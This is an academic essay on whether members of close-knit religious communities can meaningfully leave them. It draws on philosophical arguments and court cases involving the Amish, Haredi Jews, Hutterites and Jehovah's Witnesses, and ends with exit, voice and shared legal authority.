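Green observes that people who complain about a group's rules may be told to "love it or leave it". Governments have long used the same argument. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he agreed to obey them by staying in the city. Most modern philosophers reject the argument when it is applied to states. John Rawls wrote that leaving a country means leaving the language and culture in which we grew up, so freedom to emigrate does not make our acceptance of its government free. He thought that liberty of conscience, however, does make a believer's acceptance of a church's authority free.

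Green grants Kukathas that people can freely take big risks, but he doubts that leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no rights except exit. It probably is for a city-dweller who changes churches. The nineteen-year-old, however, would be leaving the only people she knows for a world with different manners and work, which is closer to emigration. Her exit may even be worse in one respect, because emigrants need not break their social ties, as Sharp (2023) points out in *The Right to Emigrate*, and most of them can at least write home.

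Some people also cannot leave a group because others decide who belongs. Green cites Sartre's account of the Jew as someone whom other people consider a Jew, and a 1992 British Columbia case. A group of men seized David Thomas, who had grown up with little connection to Coast Salish religion, and forced him through a spirit-dance initiation. The court awarded him damages. He could not have protected himself by resigning, because he had never thought of himself as a participant.

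How much a person needs in order to leave also depends on what the right to leave is for. If staying is supposed to show consent, the standard is very high. Sharp, discussing states, says that valid consent requires adequate information and an alternative whose consequences are not "extremely detrimental". Even if a government paid emigrants' expenses, he says, leaving would still carry some unavoidable burdens. Very few close communities could meet that standard, and most families couldn't either. Sharp also gives the right to emigrate a second purpose, making unequal relationships easier to escape. A bus fare and a place in a hostel may be enough for someone to escape a violent husband, but they would not show that the women who stay in the village consent to its rules. A community could therefore give its members a useful way out and still have no right to treat their staying as agreement.

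### Agency formed by relationships

Galston's list and Barry's harbour both seem to describe a person who already knows what she values and needs only information and the means to leave. Feminist philosophers have long argued that people are not like this. On a relational account of agency, people develop the ability to make choices and act on them through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and later relationships can strengthen or damage that ability. For example, a child learns from being listened to that her opinions count.

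Fagan applied this idea to exit. He had argued in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006) that some women have a right to leave but are effectively unable to use it. In *The challenge of cultural diversity* (2018), he drew on legal cases and social science to explain how this can happen. An oppressive relationship may harm a woman and also be central to who she is. If she sees herself above all as an obedient wife, leaving her husband would mean no longer being the only person she knows how to be. Fagan concludes that to use a right of exit, she must see herself as an agent, which includes having a sense of her own moral worth and being able to imagine a different life.

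This explains why a woman with money, a sister in the next town and a clear knowledge of the law may still stay with a man who beats her, which a list of resources cannot explain. The risk is that if outsiders may treat contentment as a symptom of damaged agency, nothing a woman says in defence of her life will count as evidence. Anne Phillips began *Multiculturalism without Culture* partly because she worried that fear of cultural imperialism was paralysing feminists, but she is equally critical of the habit of describing people from minority cultures as though their culture made their decisions for them.

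One reading of Fagan's condition avoids this. A devout woman may say that leaving is unthinkable in the way that a loyal friend finds betrayal unthinkable, meaning that she can imagine it and is appalled by it. Another woman may never have imagined leaving. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change their minds. If the first woman would leave to save her daughter from a forced marriage, she can evidently see leaving as something she might do. The test is imperfect because people often don't know how they would act. Officials would also have difficulty using it, though a friend or a patient social worker might manage.

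### Children who never chose to join

A child born into a community, unlike an adult convert, did not choose it, and by the time she is old enough to leave, her upbringing will have settled much of what she knows and can do. The American political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in American Education* (2002) that defenders of group rights tend to speak of a group's members as if they were all adults, and that a right of exit means little to someone whose education never prepared her to use it. He concluded that anyone who relies on a right of exit must want children to develop at least a minimal autonomy, which includes the ability to examine the commitments they grew up with and some real alternatives to them. He also thought this gives the state an interest in schooling that parents may not override.

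Barry draws a similar conclusion from John Stuart Mill, who thought that a man's liberty covers his own affairs but not his children's. Parents who say their conscience forbids science lessons are deciding for a child who has no settled conscience on the matter yet. Joel Feinberg gave the idea its usual name, a child's "right to an open future", in 1980. Adults hold some of her rights in trust until she can exercise them, and they violate that trust if they close off important choices before then.

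Every upbringing closes off some options. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably never be a gymnast. A childhood spent sampling religions might make it hard for her to live contentedly in the farming community, where life depends on habits of prayer and work that adults seldom acquire. Feinberg's principle is therefore more persuasive as a minimum than as an instruction to keep as many options open as possible. It rules out leaving a child illiterate, because illiteracy closes off nearly everything at once, but it does not show that a religious upbringing wrongs her.

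### Does a real right to leave remake the community?

The main objection to substantive exit is that its requirements of knowledge, capacity and imagination together begin to look like a liberal education. A state that had promised to tolerate a community which distrusts independent thought would be teaching it to all the community's children, including those who will never want to leave. This might end the community's way of life, even if the community survived in name.

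Economists have a theory of why the danger may be real. In *Religious Clubs*, Carvalho describes strict religious groups as clubs whose members produce things for one another, such as mutual aid, and are tempted to enjoy these without contributing. Demanding rules help by putting off uncommitted people and by making outside activities less rewarding, so that members put more time into the group.

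Suppose a community has ten members, and a day's work for it by any one of them is worth 1 to every member, or 10 in all. If a member could earn 4 for herself by working in town, she would do better to go, whatever the others did, because her own day's work in the community brings her only 1. If everyone reasons this way, each gets 4, whereas each would get 10 if everyone worked in the community. Now suppose the members have so little schooling that town work pays only 0.5. Nobody is tempted by the pay, and each gets 10. The lack of schooling has made everyone who wants to stay better off, but anyone who wants to leave must live on 0.5 instead of 4.

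Better schooling brings back the temptation, but it need not destroy the group. If town wages are 4, a member does best by working in town while the other nine work for the community, because she gets 9 from them and 4 from her job, or 13 in total. But if the community can see what she is doing and expel her, she must choose between 10 inside and 4 outside, so she will stay. In this example, schooling destroys the group only if the community cannot tell who contributes or if its members value life inside less than life outside. The example leaves out the possibility that school changes what people want, which many religious parents fear most.

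One way defenders of real exit have answered the objection is to ask less of schools. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools aim only to give students a reasonable ability to leave if they come to find membership too painful, rather than to turn them into rational choosers of their own beliefs. Rawls had similarly wanted children to learn enough about their legal rights to know, for example, that abandoning a religion is not a crime. He admitted that even this might draw children towards a liberal outlook, and said that the state might have to accept this with regret.

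Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, proposes helping people as adults rather than as children. She would keep narrow exit rights, which protect basic human rights, and add "entrance paths" that help adults join the wider society. These could include evening classes and temporary housing. They require almost nothing of the community, because people use them only after deciding to leave. For the same reason, they help the nineteen-year-old more than they help her sister or a thirty-year-old mother of four who has never seriously thought of leaving. Adult classes are also a poor substitute for learning to read in childhood.

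Rouméas (2020) argues in *Enabling Exit* that the state has a compelling interest in overseeing exit from religious associations, even if this reduces their autonomy. Under the proposal, associations with legal exemptions would give a contract to members who work for them, live in them or donate money. The contract would state the right to leave, which might make leaving less "unthinkable", and give members a basis for contesting unreasonable economic costs. If someone signs at eighteen having known no other life, the contract is weak evidence of consent, but it would still be useful to her at thirty if it entitled her to a year's living expenses.

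Reich and Okin can also accept that some communities would change but deny that this is a decisive objection. If a community lasts only because its children grow up unable to live anywhere else, it is using them to preserve something they might not want. Barry was blunter and said that liberalism cannot accommodate "deep diversity" and is right not to. This answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it must abandon the claim that exit lets a liberal state tolerate illiberal groups without judging how they live. Galston still wants to make that claim. His capacity condition is the hardest to reconcile with it, because a person who can assess other ways of life can usually assess her own.

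Some of these conditions would change a community much more than others. A state can forbid child marriage, punish employers who sack people for leaving, tell every eighteen-year-old what her rights are and pay for adult education. A community could lose all control over these matters and still keep its worship, its division of labour and most of its beliefs. Teaching literacy and arithmetic intrudes a little more, though few groups object to it. The psychological conditions are the most difficult. A state can act against threats and confinement without interfering with anyone's beliefs, but it could hardly avoid supervising what parents tell their daughters at home if it tried to make sure that every girl has a sense of her own worth and can imagine another life.

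Secondary schooling is an intermediate case. Two more years of mathematics and chemistry, with the examinations at the end, would give the nineteen-year-old much of the fitness she lacks without teaching her about other religions. Most communities could accept that. Hers ends school at fourteen because its members believe that advanced study itself breeds pride, so they would see even chemistry lessons as an attack on the faith.

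## What does leaving cost in practice, and how have courts treated that cost?

The Old Order Amish of North America also end formal schooling at about fourteen, and researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that at least 85% of Amish children eventually join the church. The share is roughly 95% in the strict Andy Weaver churches of Ohio and closer to 60% in the New Order churches, which permit more technology.

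Researchers take many of these figures from church directories, in which families list their grown children and whether each one joined. The directories show who left but not why, so researchers can't use them to tell a woman who loves Amish life from one who is afraid to leave. Strict churches keep more people. This fits the economists' account of religious clubs, in which heavy demands put off the half-hearted, but it fits Okin's argument equally well, since a strict upbringing may also make leaving harder.

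### Rumspringa and baptism

Rumspringa, Pennsylvania German for "running around", starts when Amish teenagers are about sixteen and ends with baptism, usually between eighteen and the early twenties. Parents supervise their children less during these years, and the church cannot discipline them because they are not yet members. Some teenagers buy cars, drink alcohol and wear non-Amish clothes. Most live at home, work for an Amish employer or relative, and spend Sunday evenings singing with other Amish teenagers, so they see much less of the outside world than documentaries about Rumspringa suggest.

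Rumspringa matters to the argument about exit mainly because leaving has milder consequences before baptism than after it. A young man who never joins the church will disappoint his parents, but he can usually go on eating at their table. If he is baptised and then leaves, he has broken a vow, and members shun him, more strictly in some churches than in others. The Amish therefore ask for a lifelong commitment while the consequences of refusing are still fairly mild, but the person deciding is about twenty and has had eight years of school.

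### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The US Supreme Court considered the Amish practice of ending school after eighth grade in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, and a local court had fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers five dollars each for keeping fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds at home. The Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life elsewhere. Chief Justice Warren Burger called this speculative, because the record contained no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members or that people who left became burdens on society.

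That standard is low, because a man who wanted to be a doctor and became a roofer has lost something even if he is no burden on anyone. Justice Byron White joined the majority because only two years of school were at stake, but he thought the record did show that many children left, and he pointed out that some might want careers that require formal training. Justice William Douglas wrote a partial dissent because only one of the three children had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school. He also cited a study that found 30% of the children in one Pennsylvania church had left, and other reports of rates as high as 50%.

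The political scientist Steven Mazie, writing about rumspringa in *Consenting Adults?* (2005), found that both sides of the debate about exit misjudge the Amish case, and the evidence supports him. Most teenagers see little of other ways to live during rumspringa, and it does not qualify them for college, so taking part does not prove informed consent. Yet leaving is not unthinkable for people raised Amish, since about one in seven do leave, and a much larger share leave the New Order churches. Those who leave also have skills they can sell, because many Amish men now work in carpentry or factories.

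Research in northern Indiana in the 1990s found that Amish people who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish schools. Public schools may have given children the confidence or the wish to leave, but the parents who chose them may also have been less strict to begin with.

### Leaving ultra-Orthodox Judaism

Studies of people who have left ultra-Orthodox, or Haredi, communities give more detail about what leaving is like. The sociologist Lynn Davidman interviewed about forty former Hasidic Jews for *Becoming Un-Orthodox* (2015). Many had first broken small rules in secret and then led double lives, sometimes for years, before they left openly. Leaving also meant learning how to dress, eat and talk to strangers. In 2016 Nishma Research, an American firm, surveyed 885 people who had left Orthodox communities. The respondents volunteered for the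 online survey, so their answers may not be typical. Neither study could estimate how many people wanted to leave but stayed because of what they would lose, since everyone who took part had left.

The harm from missed schooling is easier to measure. Many Haredi schools for boys in Israel teach little or no mathematics, science or English. KSL's *In Israel, former ultra-Orthodox Jews demand basic education* describes how Marciano spent more than two years catching up. He worked full-time for one year to pay for his education, studied physics and mathematics for another, and began a computer science degree at 26.

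In 2015, 53 people who had left Haredi communities sued the Israeli government, according to VINnews. They argued that it had owed them a basic education whatever their parents wanted. The Forward reports that they also complained that they could not use the government programmes that help Haredim catch up in secular subjects. If so, leaving denied them help that was available to people who stayed.

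The government blamed the parents and schools. It also argued that most of the plaintiffs had missed the seven-year deadline to sue because they were already over 25. In August 2017 a Jerusalem judge accepted the second argument and dismissed their claims. Ynet's *Former Haredim lawsuit over subpar education rejected* reports that the judge also ordered them to pay 20,000 shekels in costs, half of it to their parents and schools.

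The ruling did not settle whether the government had owed them an education, but it shows how poorly a time limit can fit this kind of harm. A man who leaves at 22 may need several years to find out what he was never taught and how that will harm him. Marciano would have been too old to bring the claim at 26, when he was starting his degree.

Israeli courts have treated Haredi schools mainly as a question of public money. In *Center for Jewish Pluralism v. Ministry of Education*, the High Court of Justice held that funding schools that ignored the core curriculum failed the test of equality. Parliament meanwhile passed a law that let Haredi boys' high schools skip the core subjects but gave them only 60% of normal funding. The High Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, as Grave-Lazi and Bob reported in *High Court*. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the court called the petition against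 the exemption "paternalistic". That description fits poorly, because some of the petitioners had been through Haredi schools themselves.

Younger boys are supposed to study at least part of the curriculum, but the Israel Democracy Institute found little enforcement. In the 2023–24 school year, the education ministry cut the budgets of only 6% of Haredi boys' elementary schools, despite clear signs that many were not teaching the required material. The High Court has since become stricter about some of the funding. Hiddush, an organisation that brought the case, reports in *From the Legal Front* (2026) that the court barred additional 2025 transfers to the Haredi parties' school networks, except for institutions that had taught the full core curriculum. The ruling may help boys who are in school now, but it does not help men who have already left school without learning subjects such as algebra.

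### Keeping a phone number

Some costs of leaving look trivial from outside. Many Haredim in Israel use "kosher" phones, which a rabbinical committee and the country's three main mobile companies designed to block messaging, video and the internet. The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis* explains that these phones have their own set of numbers. Anyone who receives a call can therefore tell whether the caller's phone is under rabbinical supervision.

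The Jerusalem Post reported that users could not move a kosher phone number to an unsupervised service. Someone who wanted a smartphone had to give up the number that friends, employers and the children's school had, and those contacts could tell from the new number why it had changed. In 2022 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, ordered companies to let adults keep their numbers when they switched. Black (2022), in *Haredi Society and the Internet*, records that Haredi leaders called the reform "a more serious threat than the Holocaust".

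The rabbinical committee went to court, and in August 2022 the High Court postponed the reform by several months. JPPI's opinion article *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim* predicted that the delay would end the reform because the government would soon leave office. The next minister, Shlomo Karhi, announced that he would cancel it. Israel National News quotes him as calling the reform an attempt to interfere with how individuals choose to use their phones. The committee still had considerable power in 2026, when a phone company told The Jerusalem Post that the committee decides which numbers kosher lines block.

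Both ministers appealed to choice, and both had a point. A man who wants to read the news without telling his neighbours needs to keep his number, but a family can use its number to show that it has no smartphone only if people who switch to smartphones have to give theirs up. Still, Hendel's order demanded less of other people than many ways of making it easier to leave would. It required mobile companies to transfer numbers, which they routinely do for other customers, but it didn't require anyone to stay friends with a man who bought a smartphone.

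### Hutterites and common property

Hutterites live in farming colonies on the North American plains and own nearly everything in common, so a member who has worked for thirty years may have no savings. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a tax case, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that members owed tax only on the subsistence they received from their colony, not on a share of its profits.

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Manitoba colony had expelled members who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of the assets their work had helped build up. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The majority relied on the colony's articles, under which all property belonged to the colony and anyone who left or was expelled had no claim to it. Green describes the result as upholding the group's religious autonomy.

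Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. He reasoned that freedom of religion includes freedom to change one's religion, so a church cannot make rules that deny its members this freedom. In his view, the colony's rules made it "as nearly impossible as can be" for people brought up there to do anything but stay and conform.

The majority's reasoning was sound if the men had agreed freely. But they had grown up among Hutterites and had accepted the articles at an age when they owned nothing and knew no other life. It is harder to say what they should have received instead. Suppose a colony of 100 people has land and machinery worth $10 million. If ten people leave with equal shares, the colony must find $1 million and may have to sell fields that the other ninety depend on. It could more easily afford to give each person who left enough for a year's rent and food, roughly as some Israeli kibbutzim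 have done. The court only had to decide whether the men owned a share, so it did not have to consider a smaller payment like this.

### Jehovah's Witnesses in Norway

Norwegian courts have examined shunning more fully than any others. Jehovah's Witnesses have about 12,000 members in Norway, and they are expected to avoid anyone who has resigned or been expelled. This includes close relatives, unless they live in the same household or there is a "necessary" family matter to settle, such as a parent's illness. Within a household, daily life continues but without shared worship. A member who keeps up unnecessary contact with a former member can lose privileges in the congregation, and can be expelled if the contact is persistent and the former member is not a relative.

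Leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, like leaving the Amish, has heavier consequences after baptism. The Borgarting Court of Appeal (2025) found that people who grow up in Witness families but are never baptised keep normal contact with their relatives, as do baptised members who stop taking part without resigning. However, Witnesses are usually baptised between fifteen and eighteen, which is younger than among the Amish.

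Norway pays registered religious communities a grant for each member. In 2021 Jehovah's Witnesses applied for grants for 12,727 people, and soon afterwards a former member wrote to the government about shunning. The county governor refused the grant in January 2022 and cancelled the community's registration that December, which also ended its right to perform legally valid marriages. The governor reasoned that shunning pressured members not to leave and that expelling baptised minors violated children's rights. The Witnesses could still meet, preach and own property, but no other community registered under Norway's new law on religious communities had lost its registration.

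The Witnesses sued and at first lost. In March 2024 the Oslo District Court held that shunning violated the rights of children, including their right to leave, but did not rule on adults. A year later the Borgarting Court of Appeal reversed. It accepted that some members stay because they would otherwise lose their families, but it did not think this amounted to undue pressure. It also found, with some doubt, that the state had not shown psychological violence against minors. The state appealed.

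On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court of Norway ruled for the Witnesses by three votes to two in *HR-2026-1009-A* (2026). Norwegian law lets the government refuse grants and registration to a community that violates children's rights or seriously violates the rights and freedoms of others, or encourages such violations. It also requires that members always be able to resign in writing. All five justices agreed that the Witnesses met this requirement, because they accept written resignations and ask for no reasons.

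The remaining question was whether shunning violated the freedom of religion of members who wanted to leave. The European Court of Human Rights had never decided such a case, so the justices adapted a test from its judgments about efforts to convert people. Those judgments distinguish ordinary persuasion from undue pressure. A Jehovah's Witness may knock on strangers' doors, for instance, but a military officer may not use his rank to convert his subordinates. All five justices agreed that a community violates the right to leave if it puts undue pressure on members to stay.

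Justice Therese Steen, writing for the majority, added that a court must also weigh the right of remaining members to choose their own company and the community's right to run itself and teach its own doctrine. Indirect pressure that follows from a religious teaching therefore counts as undue only if it is especially serious. Steen cited a European case about a monastic order that forbade its members to have contact with their parents. The parents complained, and the European court answered that contact between adult relatives is a private matter.

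The majority acknowledged that shunning can put clear psychological pressure on adults thinking of leaving. But nobody had threatened members who wanted to resign, and members knew about the practice when they joined. People who left also kept some contact with relatives, and most had gone to ordinary schools and worked among non-Witnesses. The majority thought it relevant that the Witnesses are a small group spread across Norway. Someone whose whole neighbourhood belonged to the community would be in a different position, which suggests that the nineteen-year-old's case would be stronger.

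The majority also said that the state had produced no systematic study showing that shunning keeps people from resigning. Most of the witnesses who described its harms had left despite knowing they would be shunned. This gap in the evidence is real, but it is also what one would expect if shunning works. Suppose 100 members want to leave, and 40 do so while 60 stay to keep their families. A court may conclude from the testimony of the 40 that leaving is possible, and the 60 can hardly testify without revealing that they want to leave. An anonymous survey of current members might have helped, though the community would have had little reason to assist.

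All five justices agreed that the state had not proved that children were subjected to psychological violence or "negative social control", meaning systematic pressure to obey a group's norms. The state identified only one expelled minor, a seventeen-year-old, and had no details of the case. Since 2024, elders have had more freedom to leave a minor's wrongdoing to the parents if the child is willing to change. The majority left open whether evidence of more expulsions would change the result.

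The justices disagreed about a child's right to resign. Justice Thomas Poulsen, joined by Justice Aage Thor Falkanger, thought the pressure on minors was clearly undue. A sixteen-year-old who resigns can no longer share in the religious life that takes up much of the family's time, and can expect to lose most contact with parents and siblings after moving out. Poulsen reached the same conclusion about adults, though with considerable doubt.

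Poulsen accepted that relatives may break off contact with someone who leaves, because the state cannot tell people whom to see. Poulsen objected to a community telling relatives to cut contact, backing the instruction with sanctions and intending the person who left to feel the loss. Poulsen also required less evidence than the majority. Because the law covers communities that encourage violations, Poulsen considered it enough that the practice created a real risk of preventing people from leaving. Poulsen added that members give up so many freedoms when they join that it is all the more important that they can regain them by resigning.

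The dissent is more convincing about minors. The majority's point that members know about shunning when they join is weak when applied to someone who grew up in the community and accepted baptism at fifteen. The case is closer for adults. Poulsen's distinction between an instruction and a private choice is sensible, but it would be awkward to apply because a community could delete the instruction from its books and rely on custom. The majority raised a related worry that a rule against shunning might treat communities differently depending on how open they are about it.

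The ruling also concerned only grants and registration, and nobody had asked the court to forbid shunning. Courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy, the United States and Canada had already rejected various complaints about the practice. In the German litigation, the Constitutional Court held in 2000 that judges must examine what actually happens to members as well as what the community teaches. After nationwide inquiries, a Berlin court found in 2005 that the authorities had not proved their claims.

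### What courts leave to the group

Courts are most reluctant to intervene when former members lose the company of those who remain. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Randy Wall, an estate agent expelled by a Jehovah's Witness congregation. Wall said that about half his clients were Witnesses and that he had lost their business. The Catholic Register's *Supreme court ruling a boost for religious freedom* (2018) reports that the decision was unanimous and that Wall lost because he had no legal right to his clients' business. It would have mattered to Barry whether the clients left by individual choice or on the elders' orders, but the court did not need to resolve that question.

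Courts also leave decisions about membership largely to the group, though they may review how the group reached them. In *Decision on exclusion from Jehovah's Witnesses is not set aside* (2022), the Supreme Court of Norway considered the case of a woman whom a congregation had expelled for sexual immorality after another member performed a sexual act on her while she was asleep. The court agreed to hear the case because the expulsion mattered so much to her welfare, but it reviewed only whether the congregation had got the facts materially wrong and decided that it had not.

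Judges look more closely when a group asks them to enforce an expulsion against someone's home or property. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), a Hutterite colony asked a Canadian court to remove members it had expelled. According to the legal research company Alexi, the colony had given them no opportunity to respond, and the judges were willing to act because civil or property rights were at stake. The colony lost. The ruling gave the members a right to a fair hearing before they lost their homes, but not a share of the land, so *Hofer v. Hofer* still stood.

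The law can more easily remove obstacles to leaving that do not depend on anyone's friendship or worship. A community may not use force or threats to keep a member, and in Norway it may not refuse a written resignation. Governments can also require schools to teach mathematics or phone companies to transfer numbers, but the Israeli disputes suggest that governments often lack the political will to do so. Courts have been slower to make anyone pay for schooling that a person missed years ago.

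Under rules like these, the nineteen-year-old could resign whenever she liked, and a court might protect her if the elders tried to keep her by force, but no judge in these cases would have ordered her mother to write to her. She would probably get no share of the farm, although she has worked on it since she was fourteen. She might have a claim for her missed schooling if she sued in time, but no court has yet upheld such a claim.

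## Does a right to leave help those who stay?

The Norwegian ruling on Jehovah's Witnesses concerned members who might want to leave. A member who wants to stay and have the rules change would have gained little directly from either side's opinion. Many dissenters in close-knit communities are probably in that position, since leaving is so hard. A right to leave could still help them indirectly if leaders treat members better for fear of losing them.

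The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a school or a country can leave (exit) or press for improvement (voice). Loyalty makes people stay and complain when they could leave. Hirschman thought that other economists neglected voice. Milton Friedman had favoured school vouchers because they would let parents express their views of a school by taking their children out. Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

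### Threatening to leave

In *Voting with Your Feet*, Warren (2011) argues that democratic theorists have been too quick to dismiss exit as something that belongs in markets. Speaking up takes time and confidence, and it achieves nothing if nobody listens. A woman whom the elders never call on at meetings may still be able to leave, and elders who know this have a reason to ask what she wants while she is still there. The right to leave can therefore lead to more discussion even if nobody leaves.

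*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) sets out when a threat to leave works. In its model, a government gives way to a citizen only if it would lose more from her departure than from conceding, and only if she would lose less by leaving than the concession is worth to her. Suppose a rule change is worth 5 to a member of a community. If she would lose 3 by leaving, she might go, and leaders who need her should listen. If she would lose 8, they can ignore her, because she would be worse off outside than under the existing rules.

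One example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to complain, because it could have moved its money abroad.

This is not very encouraging for religious dissenters. A threat to leave is most useful to people who have somewhere to go and whom the others would miss. In a farming community, that might be the best mechanic, but probably not a girl who works in the kitchen. If Okin is right that the members with most reason to leave are often the least able to, their threats will also be the least believable. Even a successful threat may win only a private favour. The elders could lend the nineteen-year-old money for college but keep the rule on schooling for her sister and everyone else.

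Clark, Golder and Golder go further and conclude that voice has no power without the ability to leave. This follows from their model, in which leaders and members compete for shares of a fixed total and the leaders already know what each member would do. Real leaders often don't know how much a rule hurts members. Elders might change their minds after hearing a woman explain for the first time why she wants to study, even if she doesn't intend to leave. Still, the conclusion is a useful warning against assuming that giving members a vote or a committee is enough, because leaders who are sure that nobody can leave may listen and do nothing.

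### When the reformers go

A threat to leave works best if nobody has to carry it out. Suppose that 30 of a community's 100 members want to change a rule, and 20 of them leave. The 10 reformers who stay are only 12.5% of the remaining 80 members, down from 30%. If a majority can change the rule, the reformers needed 21 more supporters before the departures and need 31 afterward, from the same 70 people. The departures might make some of those 70 reconsider, but 14 of them would have to change sides just to bring the reformers back to 30%.

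The calculation probably understates the loss, because it treats all reformers as equally effective. The first to leave are likely to be those with some schooling, savings and self-confidence, who would have argued best for change. Hirschman saw the same problem in public education. When the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the officials who run the public schools may simply be glad to get fewer complaints.

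Albert Hirschman compared exit and voice to a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through one outlet is lost to the other. This suggests that people might speak up more if they could not leave, and sometimes they do. The political scientist Luis Medina gives the example of a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supply alone, so such a rise is more likely to make people protest together.

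However, people who cannot leave do not always protest. Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person may do neither. For those who stay, the worst arrangement may therefore be an exit that is difficult but not impossible. The boldest members leave, and the others cannot credibly threaten to follow and have too few allies to speak up.

None of this justifies making it harder to leave. Zucker observes that the obstacles that keep women from leaving are also likely to keep them from taking part in a community's deliberations. A woman with no money and little schooling is in a poor position to challenge the elders, whether or not she is allowed to leave. Zucker cites Gurpreet Mahajan's account of the Parsis in India, in which several liberal men led reforms that made the community's family law fairer to women, but the women had no part in the process.

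### Wanting both faith and rights

A member whose community treats her badly may not want to leave it. She may want to keep her religion, family and neighbours and also have the rights other citizens have. A right of exit does not give her both. It also leaves her to end the injustice herself, by finding money and somewhere else to live, while those who wronged her stay where they are.

Weinstock's chapter sought to go beyond the view that a woman's staying in her community shows what she values more. Suppose belonging is worth 10 to her, harsh treatment subtracts 4, and life outside would be worth 3. She stays because 6 is more than 3. The state can infer that she prefers membership with harsh treatment to life outside, but not that the treatment is acceptable or that she should have to endure it to belong. Anne Phillips also doubted that exit could achieve what political theorists expected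 of it, since many people want neither to leave their communities nor to accept how those communities treat them.

In *Krytycznie o „wyjściu”*, a critical article on exit, Dudek (2014) argues that if a state stays out of a community's affairs because members can leave, a member must leave to get the full protection of her civil rights. The state in effect has full citizens and partial ones, and the partial ones can become full citizens only by giving up their communities. Dudek adds that governments may like this arrangement because it requires so little of them.

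Kukathas would answer that the other members never agreed to associate with the dissenter on her terms. That answer has some force if she wants to lead the prayers, but less if the dispute is about her house or children and the state has given the community legal authority over them, because the community is then using public power as well as deciding whom to associate with.

In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar criticises both main positions. Kukathas would leave the community alone, so a woman can either accept its treatment of her or leave. Okin would have the state's law override the community's, which Shachar calls an "either-your-rights-or-your-culture ultimatum". She objects that Okin treats women who remain loyal to their traditions as victims and overlooks those who reinterpret religious texts or resist from within. This is somewhat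 unfair to Okin, who later wrote that many women want to stay and be treated fairly. But Shachar is right that a woman can value her tradition while suffering under it, and that neither leaving it nor abolishing it would give her what she wants.

### Dividing authority over a divorce

Shachar's alternative, joint governance, starts from the observation that a single legal dispute usually raises several questions. A divorce settles whether two people are still married, and also who gets the house, who pays support and where the children live. Under her "no monopoly" rule, neither the state nor the community may decide all of these questions.

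Shachar expects that many communities would choose to decide who is married, because rules about marriage and descent determine who belongs to them. The state would then decide about money and children. Completing a divorce would therefore take both a religious court to declare the marriage over and a civil court to divide the property. This would prevent the religious court from leaving the wife destitute and the civil court from telling believers whom their religion regards as married.

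Israel's Supreme Court once divided a dispute in much this way. A Muslim girl's parents had not been married to each other. A sharia court, which had sole authority over paternity among Muslims, held that she had no legal claim against the man said to be her father. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place but held that she must be able to claim support. It sent the case back to a civil court, which could order the man to pay if, for example, a DNA test showed that he was her biological father.

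The *get*, the Jewish divorce document, shows why the division matters. Some husbands agree to give one only if their wives surrender property, support or custody, and rabbis cannot force a husband to consent. In 1983, some of the most conservative Orthodox representatives in New York therefore asked the state to help. The resulting law required anyone applying for a civil divorce to swear that they had removed any barriers to their spouse's remarriage.

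That did nothing about a husband who waited for his wife to file for civil divorce. Ontario's 1986 law covered both spouses and let courts set aside a settlement if one spouse had made concessions in return for a religious divorce. New York revised its law in 1992 so that judges could consider a husband's refusal to grant a religious divorce when dividing property.

Shachar calls these laws a dual system and thinks they help individual women but give the community no reason to reconsider the rule that gives husbands this power. In *Transformative accommodation*, a chapter of her 2001 book, she prefers a version of joint governance that uses conflict between state and community to change both. A member who can't get a remedy from one authority on some matter can take it to the other. A community that treats wives badly therefore risks losing its authority over divorce, for example.

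This is also a kind of exit, but from one court rather than a whole way of life. Zucker's related proposal, "gradational exit", would let a person withdraw from a single practice and remain a member in other respects. A threat to use another court should be more credible than a threat to leave one's family, and a woman who does use another court is still there to argue for reform.

Dividing authority has limits, however. If religious law determines who is married and lets only the husband end the marriage, a man who cares more about revenge than money can still refuse, even if a civil court makes refusal expensive, because the court cannot give his wife a *get*. Financial pressure can also make a *get* invalid, since the husband must give it freely. Some Orthodox rabbis objected to the 1992 law because a man who feared losing property might not be acting freely.

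Researchers disagree about how well such arrangements work. *Transforming Transformative Accommodation*, a study of maintenance suits by Palestinian Muslim women, reports that some have found competition between religious and secular courts can lead the religious courts to reform under certain circumstances. Shachar's model seems needlessly complicated to others, including Russell Sandberg and colleagues, who returned to it in *Britain's Religious Tribunals* after examining how three tribunals, including a Jewish and a Catholic one, handle divorce.

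### Can outside help make things worse?

Parekh warned in his reply to Okin that a community that outsiders constantly harass or ridicule is likely to "panic, close ranks" and lose the confidence to change. Shachar agrees that members of a threatened minority often feel obliged to defend its traditions instead of reforming them, and cites the Shah Bano case. In 1985, India's Supreme Court ordered a man to keep supporting Shah Bano, his elderly Muslim ex-wife. Many Muslim leaders saw this as an attack on their religious law, and Shah Bano herself renounced the judgment. The next year, Parliament passed a law meant to limit what divorced Muslim women could claim.

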